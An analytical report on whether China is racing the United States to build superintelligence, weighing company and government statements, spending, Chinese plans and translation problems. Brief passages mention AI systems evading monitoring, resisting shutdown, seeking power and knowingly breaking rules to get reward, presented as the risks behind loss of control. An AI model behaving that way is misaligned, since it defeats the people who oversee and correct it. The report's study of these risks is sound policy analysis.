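# Does China aim at superintelligence, and how does believing in a race change existential risk?

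## The dispute, its terms and the American aims China is compared with

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). Several American companies have announced that they are building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, and American officials tell the public that the country must win an AI race against China. Scholars disagree about whether China is in such a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing, and that an American rush to build superintelligence could provoke a race in which people lose control of the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in June 2024, writing that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that the survival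 of the free world would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote this passage as the essence of the case for racing.

The disagreement matters to an American developer deciding whether to skip a safety test to stay ahead of China. Skipping the test gains nothing if nobody in China is trying to build superintelligence first. If somebody is, the choice is harder, because the delay might let a rival who is no more careful build it first.

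### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence*, often shortened to ASI, means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

Authors define AGI differently. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require that level in every cognitive domain, along with the ability to pursue complex goals independently over long periods. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, set a higher bar in November 2024, defining AGI as a system that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. It repeated that definition in its paper *Two Loops* (March 2026). AGI in this sense is already close to superintelligence, so a call to race for "AGI" can mean quite different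 things depending on who makes it.

The word superintelligence is also used inconsistently. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence* describes the company's goal as systems that perform tasks as well as humans or better, which most authors would call AGI.

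*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. It is why many authors expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI improves algorithms, the quality of AI chips and the capacity to manufacture them, and they think AI coding agents may already show its early stages. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

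*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. According to Outlook India's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the abilities to evade monitoring, follow long-term plans and resist shutdown would make this possible, but current systems do not have them at the level required. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It is narrower than the "catastrophic" risk that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, which starts at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight, because humanity could recover from some catastrophes.

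A *race*, finally, is a contest in which at least two parties try to reach the same goal first and each speeds up because of the other. Ordinary competition has no such goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that "there is no GDP race", because countries compete over growth indefinitely and one that falls behind this decade may catch up in the next. A race needs an end point, and the only plausible one they can find is a *decisive advantage*, a technological lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Two carmakers that add voice assistants to their dashboards are competing but not racing. A laboratory that brings forward the training of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) because it fears that a foreign rival will reach superintelligence first believes that it is in a race, but it is in one only if the rival is also trying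 to get there first.

### Three signs of an aim at superintelligence

Nobody can observe an aim directly, and both governments and companies have reasons to misstate theirs. Three signs can serve as evidence that an actor aims at superintelligence:

1. It names the goal and expects to reach it soon.
2. It commits money and computing power to that goal.
3. It believes that the first to arrive gains a decisive advantage.

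This test is the report's own rather than an established one, although its first and third signs resemble assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say underlie the case for racing.

The first sign is the easiest to observe but also the easiest to fake. A company may say it is pursuing superintelligence to attract investors and recruits, while a government with a secret programme would not announce it. The expected timing matters as much as the stated goal, since an actor that expects AGI only in the distant future has little reason to hurry.

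Spending is better evidence than talk because it costs more, but a data centre can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable model line. According to the company's figures, the computing power allotted to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class then fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Staff moved much of the freed capacity to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. An outsider who saw only the total would have noticed almost no change. Large capital budgets for AI therefore count towards the second sign only when there is some evidence of what the machines are for.

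The third sign, a belief that AGI gives a first-mover advantage, separates an ambition from a reason to race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* a series of exercises they ran at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who held this belief recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The yardstick measures whether an actor holds the belief, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how either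 the United States or China might lose influence as AGI develops, as well as gain it.

### What American companies aim at

OpenAI has published the most precise dates. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company's chief executive set two targets in a livestream that October: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and an AI able to handle whole research projects by 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a statement of 6 September, declared the first target met and dated the second to March 2028. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's own measurements show the limits of this claim, since over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed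 at least one human intervention.

An automated researcher is the component that would make recursive self-improvement possible, though it is not itself superintelligence. OpenAI describes its progress in terms of recursive self-improvement, but says that it does not yet know how to reach the full version safely and that it should not necessarily pursue a rapid one. On the first sign, then, OpenAI has named and dated a machine that could lead to superintelligence, but has left open whether to proceed that far.

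The same statement gives some evidence on the second sign, and this evidence is more telling than a construction budget because it concerns computing power used for AI research itself. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 days for every day worked by a human in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer days in total than the humans.

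Meta has used the word "superintelligence" more directly. In the June 2025 memo founding Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and committed to doing what it would take for Meta to lead. Quartz reported that Meta had invested $14.3 billion that month in Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. It also reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million for researchers.

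Seventeen months later, on 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang warned in a post that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He also called it lazy for his industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to make it safe. Days earlier, an employee of the rival company Anthropic had claimed to have used its model Claude to help find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the claim as unverified.

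Wang's post is good evidence that a senior person at Meta expects superintelligence soon, but weaker evidence about what Meta will do. In a follow-up of 23 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed its model Muse for months on safety grounds. He also pointed out that Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. If Meta follows that advice, its spending is weaker evidence about superintelligence than its memos are. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang nowhere promised that Meta would slow down or stop.

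Other company leaders also forecast short timelines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields was possible as early as 2026, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away. Elon Musk said on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had already arrived, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. Few others would say so, which suggests that a race to superintelligence has no agreed finishing line.

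On the third sign, company leaders tend to speak of countries more than of firms. Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, although Amodei has since called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier development. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in favour of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals", a phrase that Rendall and colleagues quote. The leading American companies show the first sign plainly, the second in large part, and the third at least in their chief executives' public statements.

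### What the American government aims at

The clearest official call for a race came from the USCC, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2000 to report on what the economic relationship with China means for national security (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). In its annual report of 19 November 2024, the Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations and included a role for the Pentagon. Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, objected the same day that the Commission had called for a militarised race on thin evidence about China.

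The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), made a similar proposal for several AGI "moonshots" running in parallel, one of them a computing cluster on a military site in the Washington region. Both documents name the goal, but neither body can spend public money on it. The documents therefore show what influential advisers wanted but don't establish what the government decided.

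The government's own documents use different words. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says it is imperative that the United States and its allies win. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to find and remove burdensome regulations that hold back American leadership. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of that December, says leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". Leadership and dominance have no fixed end point, and a country that gains them can lose them again. It can seek them by selling more chips, getting more businesses to use AI or building better weapons.

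The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest the government has come to the Commission's programme, at least in rhetoric. The order, as printed in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, places America "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and ExecutiveGov reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo mission. The mission puts public money and computing power into AI, but its stated purpose is more modest than building superintelligence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to speed up scientific discovery.

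Some of the US government's conduct also fits badly with a race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing, an actor tries to slow its competitors' frontier development as well as speed up its own. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The evidence is stronger on the third sign. Trump proclaimed in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The USCC reasoned similarly in its 2025 report, which gave a prominent place to quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the USCC's prediction that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy.

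On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence", so the term in later federal documents is not useful evidence of what the government aims to build. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate "SI" accord at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* attributes the change to a wish to improve the public's opinion of AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which covers exactly what federal law already called artificial intelligence, namely any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A federal document about software for sorting benefit claims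 may now use the new term. An analyst in Beijing who counted the term in American documents would badly overestimate Washington's ambitions, and an American who counts a translated Chinese term can make the same mistake about Beijing's.

Several American companies aim to build superintelligence or the means of producing it. The US government aims for dominance in AI and speaks of a race, but has not clearly defined what would count as winning. A fair comparison matches Chinese companies with OpenAI and Meta, and the Chinese leadership with the White House. Comparing Zuckerberg's memo with a Chinese ministry's plan would not show that only America wants superintelligence, because one comes from a company and the other from a state.

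### The argument in four premises

The claim that a wrong belief about China raises existential risk rests on four premises:

1. China is not racing to superintelligence.
2. Many Americans, including some who build AI or make policy on it, believe that it is.
3. That belief makes developers less careful, and it may provoke the race that they fear.
4. Less care raises existential risk.

Rendall and colleagues hold all four. They state the first cautiously, saying that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was firmer. He testified to a committee of the House of Representatives on 16 April that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal. His statement covers only policymakers, so a Chinese company could still aim at AGI, as OpenAI does under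 a government that talks of dominance.

The second premise is the easiest to support. The Commission's recommendation and the Action Plan's title show that the belief influences policy in Washington, and lobbying by technology companies has helped spread it. Common Dreams lists "if we don't do it, China will" among the frequent arguments against slowing down. People who think that China wants to reach superintelligence first hold the racing belief, but those who think only that China is ahead in selling or applying AI do not.

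Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. People who think they are in a race resist rules on their own work and move time and money from safety research to speed. But the belief about China matters only if it changes what developers do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing rests partly on the assumption that some other actor is racing or soon will be, and that without this assumption there is no urgent need to race. Someone who thinks racing is worthwhile whatever China does would not slow down on learning that China was not racing. American companies also compete fiercely with one another. If OpenAI hurries because of Meta, a correct view of China's aims would change little. The premise needs evidence that fear of China adds to this domestic pressure, either in the companies or among the officials who decide how strictly to regulate them.

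Its second half, about provocation, means that whether the first premise is true can change over time. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if belief in a race spreads. A belief that China is racing that was false in 2024 could therefore become true later, partly because Americans acted on it. Evidence that China was racing in 2027 would not show that Americans who believed this in 2024 had been right.

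The fourth premise assumes that careless development could produce a system that escapes control. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that already knowingly break rules to get reward, and to how little developers know about why a model behaves as it does. Experts are divided, but many take the risk seriously. In a 2023 survey, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a 2025 strategy paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (who had not yet joined Meta) warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

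Developing AI quickly doesn't have to mean developing it carelessly, though, as defenders of racing point out. Some argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so faster progress also brings safety knowledge sooner. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead for extra safety work. If the first premise is false, the third and fourth can still be true. A real race would be dangerous for the same reasons as an imagined one, but correcting American beliefs would no longer remove the danger.

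## What the Chinese government wants from AI

Whether China is racing to superintelligence has to be answered separately for its government and its companies. The government's aims are easier to study because Beijing publishes long plans with dated targets. Most of these targets concern the size of the AI industry, independence from foreign technology and the use of AI across the economy. Some plans also contain a term that translators often render as AGI. Even the analysts who think Beijing is pursuing AGI quote no central document that names superintelligence as a goal.

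### The 2017 plan and its goal for 2030

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the text in English. By 2030 the State Council wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, and it set out three stages on the way:

| Year | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
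|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The sums are targets for the size of an industry, so they don't show what the state would spend. Under the plan, companies choose the technologies while the government plans, supports and regulates. Central government spending on AI research seems to have been small. In April 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate between two invented characters, a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", on whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic puts spending on the state's AI "megaproject" of those years at $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

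The plan opens with the aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The drafters applied this to AI as a whole, including industrial robots, speech recognition, chips and defence, though it sounds like the belief that gives a country a reason to race. They also listed what China lacked, such as original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The closest they came to superintelligence was a research task on systems combining people and machines, whose learning and reflection should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The same list includes virtual reality and unmanned ships.

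Chinese industry appears to have passed one of the 2030 targets five years early. Kayhan's *برگ برنده چین در رقابت جهانی هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian newspaper article relaying the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts the core AI industry at over $179 billion (roughly 1.2 trillion yuan) in 2025, although the definition of "core" may have changed since 2017. Passing the target did not end the competition, whereas people who believe in a race expect whoever reaches superintelligence first to win it.

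### One Chinese term with two meanings

In the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), *rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence and *tongyong* means general or in common use. The phrase can mean AGI, or merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can translate a letter and also write computer code. General-purpose AI already exists, so a government that wants it may not be seeking AGI.

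The ambiguity makes it unclear what the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, meant when it stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it at a meeting in April 2023. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, China's top leaders had never used the term before. They may have meant AI as capable as a person, or just chatbots like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

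A couple of months later, the Party's newspaper *People's Daily* ran a commentary that referred to the meeting and contrasted the term with "specialised AI". The commentator used the term for systems that can do several kinds of task, and thought even these were at an early stage. Party media often clarify big announcements this way, so the commentary is good evidence of the intended meaning, although it does not record what the leaders discussed.

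The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also interpreted the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* modestly, making it one focus of a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, whereas the largest American clusters had about 100,000.

One passage in the 2017 plan may or may not refer to AGI, depending on the translation. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites the passage as proof that AGI was already a research target, translating it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina translates what appears to be the same item as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Chinese grammar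 allows both readings, because *tongyong* can describe either the intelligence or the models.

Jamestown reads the item as a State Council plan to develop a theory of AGI, five years before ChatGPT, while DigiChina reads it as a request for mathematical models that many AI systems could share, which is ordinary in computer science. The context favours DigiChina's reading, because the item comes at the end of a list about big data, after language and image processing, and the same box asks for "common" computing models for swarm intelligence, where "common" clearly doesn't refer to AGI. Jamestown also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term for AGI, which is hard to reconcile with its own quotation.

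The modest reading is not always right, though. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft paper on AI governance by the university institute Tsinghua AIIG and the technology company Alibaba, uses both senses in one sentence. It describes AI as moving from specialised to general uses, then gives *tongyong rengong zhineng* as another name for "strong AI", the older term for a machine with human-like intelligence. Translators have to judge the intended meaning from context.

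### "AI Plus" and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

Xi Jinping restated the government's priorities at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported that he called for mobilising resources nationwide, relying on China's own technology and giving priority to "application-oriented development".

The State Council followed in August with its opinions on "AI Plus", a strategy for spreading AI through the economy and public life. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official texts, writes in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) that the strategy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. He stresses that it is "not a single funding program or technology project". The State Council's target is for new smart devices and AI agents to reach over 70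 percent of their potential users by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage with an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

China could meet these targets without building AGI, because they measure how many people and firms use AI, and weaker systems could be used just as widely. The part on science is closer to what American companies are attempting, since it includes automated research and engineering. Like the American Genesis Mission, it involves using AI to speed up discovery. Jamestown reads the opinions as tying AGI to China's plans for modernisation, but none of the Chinese phrases it quotes contains the term for AGI. The phrases refer to AI agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, which Jamestown calls "AGI-adjacent".

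The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, continues in the same direction. According to a Xinhua report relayed by Kayhan, the plan prioritizes key AI technologies and AI Plus. The report also gives a Chinese target of over $1.5 trillion for AI-related industries by the end of 2030, about the same as the 2017 plan's 10 trillion yuan. The report mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, though a news summary could omit a phrase from a long plan.

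The largest sums of state money come from banks and funds. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, through equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. ChinaTalk's Believer sees this as proof of commitment and points out that the bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority. The Skeptic replies that the money also covers robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aviation, and that it comes to $28 billion a year, against an intended $100 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. State banks also dislike risky research. The third round of a national chip fund adds $47 billion. That money would help a programme to build AGI, but it would also make sense if China wanted only to stop depending on foreign chips.

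### Evidence that Beijing pursues AGI

The most detailed study of Chinese research on AGI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2023 its researchers Hannas, Chang, Riesenhuber and Chou tested whether Chinese scientists who said they were working towards AGI were really doing the research. They sorted the obstacles to human-like AI into a dozen categories, such as memory, reasoning and learning from few examples. They then searched Chinese and English publications from 2018 to 2022 for work on these obstacles, had experts select the relevant papers, and looked for more papers by the same scientists.

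The team ended up with 850 papers by over 2,000 authors. Five institutions in Beijing accounted for about 70 percent of the papers. A separate group of 61 papers discussed AGI in general without addressing a particular obstacle. They concluded that China's claim to be working towards AGI is genuine.

The papers are good evidence about scientists but weaker evidence about the state. The team excluded thousands of papers on routine subjects such as self-driving cars, so the 850 cannot show what share of Chinese work aims at AGI. It also counted studies of human-like skills whether or not the scientists had AGI in mind, so a laboratory that only wanted better machine vision might have published the same papers. The team made no comparable count for the United States and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce its expert selection. It did not focus on large language models, the route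 American companies took. It inferred Beijing's intent partly from the 2017 plan, which it read as naming general AI as a key to a first-mover advantage, but in DigiChina's translation that advantage concerns AI as a whole.

CSET also described Wuhan's growth into a centre for AGI in a 2022 report, and suggested a year later that the city was testing and deploying what Beijing's researchers develop. In late 2022, Peking University and the Wuhan city government founded an AI institute whose chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, oversees a team deploying AGI in the region. CSET described its data on Wuhan as limited, but if its account is right, deploying AI in a city can be part of research towards AGI as well as an alternative to it.

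Zhu also runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which is the best evidence that the central government supports AGI in the strong sense. The Beijing city government and two national ministries backed its founding in 2020. Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, so "AGI" is clearly the right translation. In October 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for AGI. The central government therefore sponsors AGI research. But BIGAI accounted for only 39 of CSET's 850 papers, and a government can fund one such laboratory without expecting AGI soon or trying to build it first.

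Jamestown also describes several local plans. In May 2023, Beijing's city government promised to pool computing power, open up training data and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai issued its own AGI programme in April 2025. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and helped run a competition for over 300 teams, with large subsidies for winners who set up in the province. Inner Mongolia, a region with many data centres, held a contest for more than 120 companies.

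These plans show that *tongyong rengong zhineng* had become a popular label for local industrial policy. Some probably refer to AGI proper, especially Beijing's, which goes beyond the language models of the time. But Beijing also wanted to use the results in medicine, finance and self-driving cars, and Anhui was paying companies to move to the province. ChinaTalk's Skeptic makes the same objection about the fine print. A mayor who subsidises an "AGI" start-up may want the jobs and tax revenue whether or not it builds AGI.

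Jamestown's broader argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that Beijing sees developing frontier models and spreading the use of AI as goals that support each other. Businesses that use AI bring in money and political support, and advances at the frontier reduce dependence on foreigners. Officials' statements about applications therefore do not prove that they have no interest in AGI. The American government likewise promotes the everyday use of AI while American companies pursue superintelligence.

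The quotations Jamestown uses to connect these two pillars to AGI only weakly support its argument. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to gain the upper hand in AI, which Jamestown calls a "tacit endorsement of AGI". But he was speaking about AI in general, and his speech put applications first. Jamestown also quotes a June 2025 ministry meeting on "general large models" and "industry-specific large models" to show that AGI had entered industrial policy. The contrast with industry-specific models suggests that officials meant general-purpose models rather than AGI.

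### Evidence that it does not

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI strategy, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They saw no sign of a Manhattan Project-style effort to build it. They reported that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed Beijing's interest in AI to its wish to move the economy away from low-cost exports, which requires ordinary firms to adopt the technology.

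Their claim that AGI was not a national target is consistent with the local plans and BIGAI, since neither commits the whole country to a date or a large budget. Their description of the advisers allows for important exceptions. Gao Wen, one of the most prolific authors in CSET's collection, runs a large state-backed laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". He also called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. At least one scientist with access to the leadership therefore connects progress towards AGI with national rivalry, though a transition could take decades.

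ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic in its debate made the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI within years, and said AI was one of many government priorities. It also pointed out that treating "China" as a single actor hides the difference between ambitious company founders and officials who want practical results. ChinaTalk reached this verdict in early 2025 and warned that it could change.

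The Skeptic also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, as saying that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm Americans. That objection is fair. A government that was racing would have every reason to say the same thing, so Ding's statement is weak evidence unless China's conduct supports it.

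The licensing of chatbots is one example of such conduct. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months to offer it to the public, while the internet regulator finished its rules and granted a licence. A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive advantage would be reluctant to delay its own companies in this way. But the delay shows less about how fast Beijing wants research to go than about how much it values control over what chatbots tell the public, because Baidu could keep training new models while it waited.

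Beijing's support for open-source AI also fits poorly with a race. A country seeking a decisive advantage would normally keep its best models to itself, since anyone can download a published model, including American rivals. But a country that is behind gives away little by publishing, and it gains users and goodwill. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected official support for open models to continue because of these benefits. If Chinese models took the lead and Beijing then stopped companies from publishing them, that would be a meaningful sign that its aims had changed.

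### Official statements in late 2026

The fullest recent account of AI as a contest between states is an essay by State Security Minister Chen Yixin, published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI the "main arena" in which countries compete over technology, and a "new arena" for strategic competition between the great powers.

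*中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singaporean Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, quotes Chen's original wording, which again shows the risks of translation. Chen's *zhu zhanchang*, literally "main battlefield", is blunter than Cowhig's "main arena". Cowhig's "new arena" is *xin saidao*, literally "new racetrack", but officials also use *saidao* for any promising line of business, so Chen was not necessarily announcing a race. Jamestown translates the same word as "avenues" in a passage on emerging industries.

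Chen proposed familiar responses to the rivalry. He repeated the leadership's call for national mobilisation, self-reliance and a focus on applications. He also asked for more work on basic theory, chips and software, and for shared data and computing networks. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) connects the essay with the national-security reforms in the new five-year plan.

Chen listed six risks: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage, foreign control of technology, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. He did not list a rival reaching superintelligence first. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) quotes him as writing that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He therefore expects a military advantage from using AI well, which does not require reaching any particular level of AI first. As head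 of the security service, Chen has professional reasons to stress threats. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he saw the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

The government's reaction to the American model Claude Mythos looks more like racing than anything in Chen's essay. Mythos, from Anthropic, can find security flaws in software automatically. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026), Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and one of them, Z.AI, said in August that it had done so. The goal was a specific cyber capability that a rival already had, which is very different from trying to reach superintelligence first. Still, the episode shows how quickly Beijing can respond when it sees a threat.

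The day after Chen's essay, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. This refusal does not reveal China's goal. China might refuse because it wants superintelligence first, or because it wants only to catch up and fears that a pause would keep it in second place. The Journal's reporters found that officials and researchers were focused on catching up. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise described Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

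Later exchanges with Washington need careful reading because President Trump decided to rename AI "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported on 26 September that the Chinese foreign ministry "attaches importance" to the new term. The American order applies the term to ordinary AI, so the ministry's statement is not evidence that China wants superintelligence. Similarly, "SI" means any AI used in military decisions in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which covers the November talks between Trump and Xi. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in such decisions, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

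The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts Trump's claim to lead the world in superintelligence with Xi's speeches earlier in the year. Trump made the claim at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. In July, Xi called for open-source AI and help for developing countries, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The speech suits a government that wants customers for its technology and influence over the rules, but it would also suit one that was behind and wanted the leader to share.

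*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that a mid-November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, discussed an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) in which AI could come to threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". If "explosion" is right, an authoritative Party publication now takes seriously the process that American companies expect to lead to superintelligence. Some readers treat the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A government could also fear an intelligence explosion without wanting one, although it would have to think one possible before it could race towards it.

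### Whether China could have a secret programme

The evidence so far is public, and CSET points out that countries do not usually publish strategic research. How strongly this evidence counts against a secret Chinese programme depends on the kind of programme.

A programme that copied the American approach would need a very large number of advanced chips working together, along with buildings, electricity and cooling. Satellites could photograph the construction and the power lines. American export controls have made the best chips scarce in China, so the state would probably have to take them from its own companies or smuggle them in. Companies would notice the shortage, and their engineers might leave for jobs they could not discuss.

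In 2024, by contrast, China added an estimated one million or more AI chips but spread them over many small clusters, many of them underused, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic. A government with a secret crash programme would have been gathering those chips together. This is good evidence against a large programme at that time, but it is too old to rule one out in late 2026.

A smaller programme would be much easier to hide. A few hundred researchers at a military university could look for a new method, perhaps inspired by the brain, with modest computing power. Until at least 2022, Chinese researchers published much of their work of this kind openly, and CSET could identify them by name. It would be suspicious if many of them stopped publishing at once but kept their jobs. CSET's researchers recommended a permanent national effort to follow foreign publications, which could detect such gaps.

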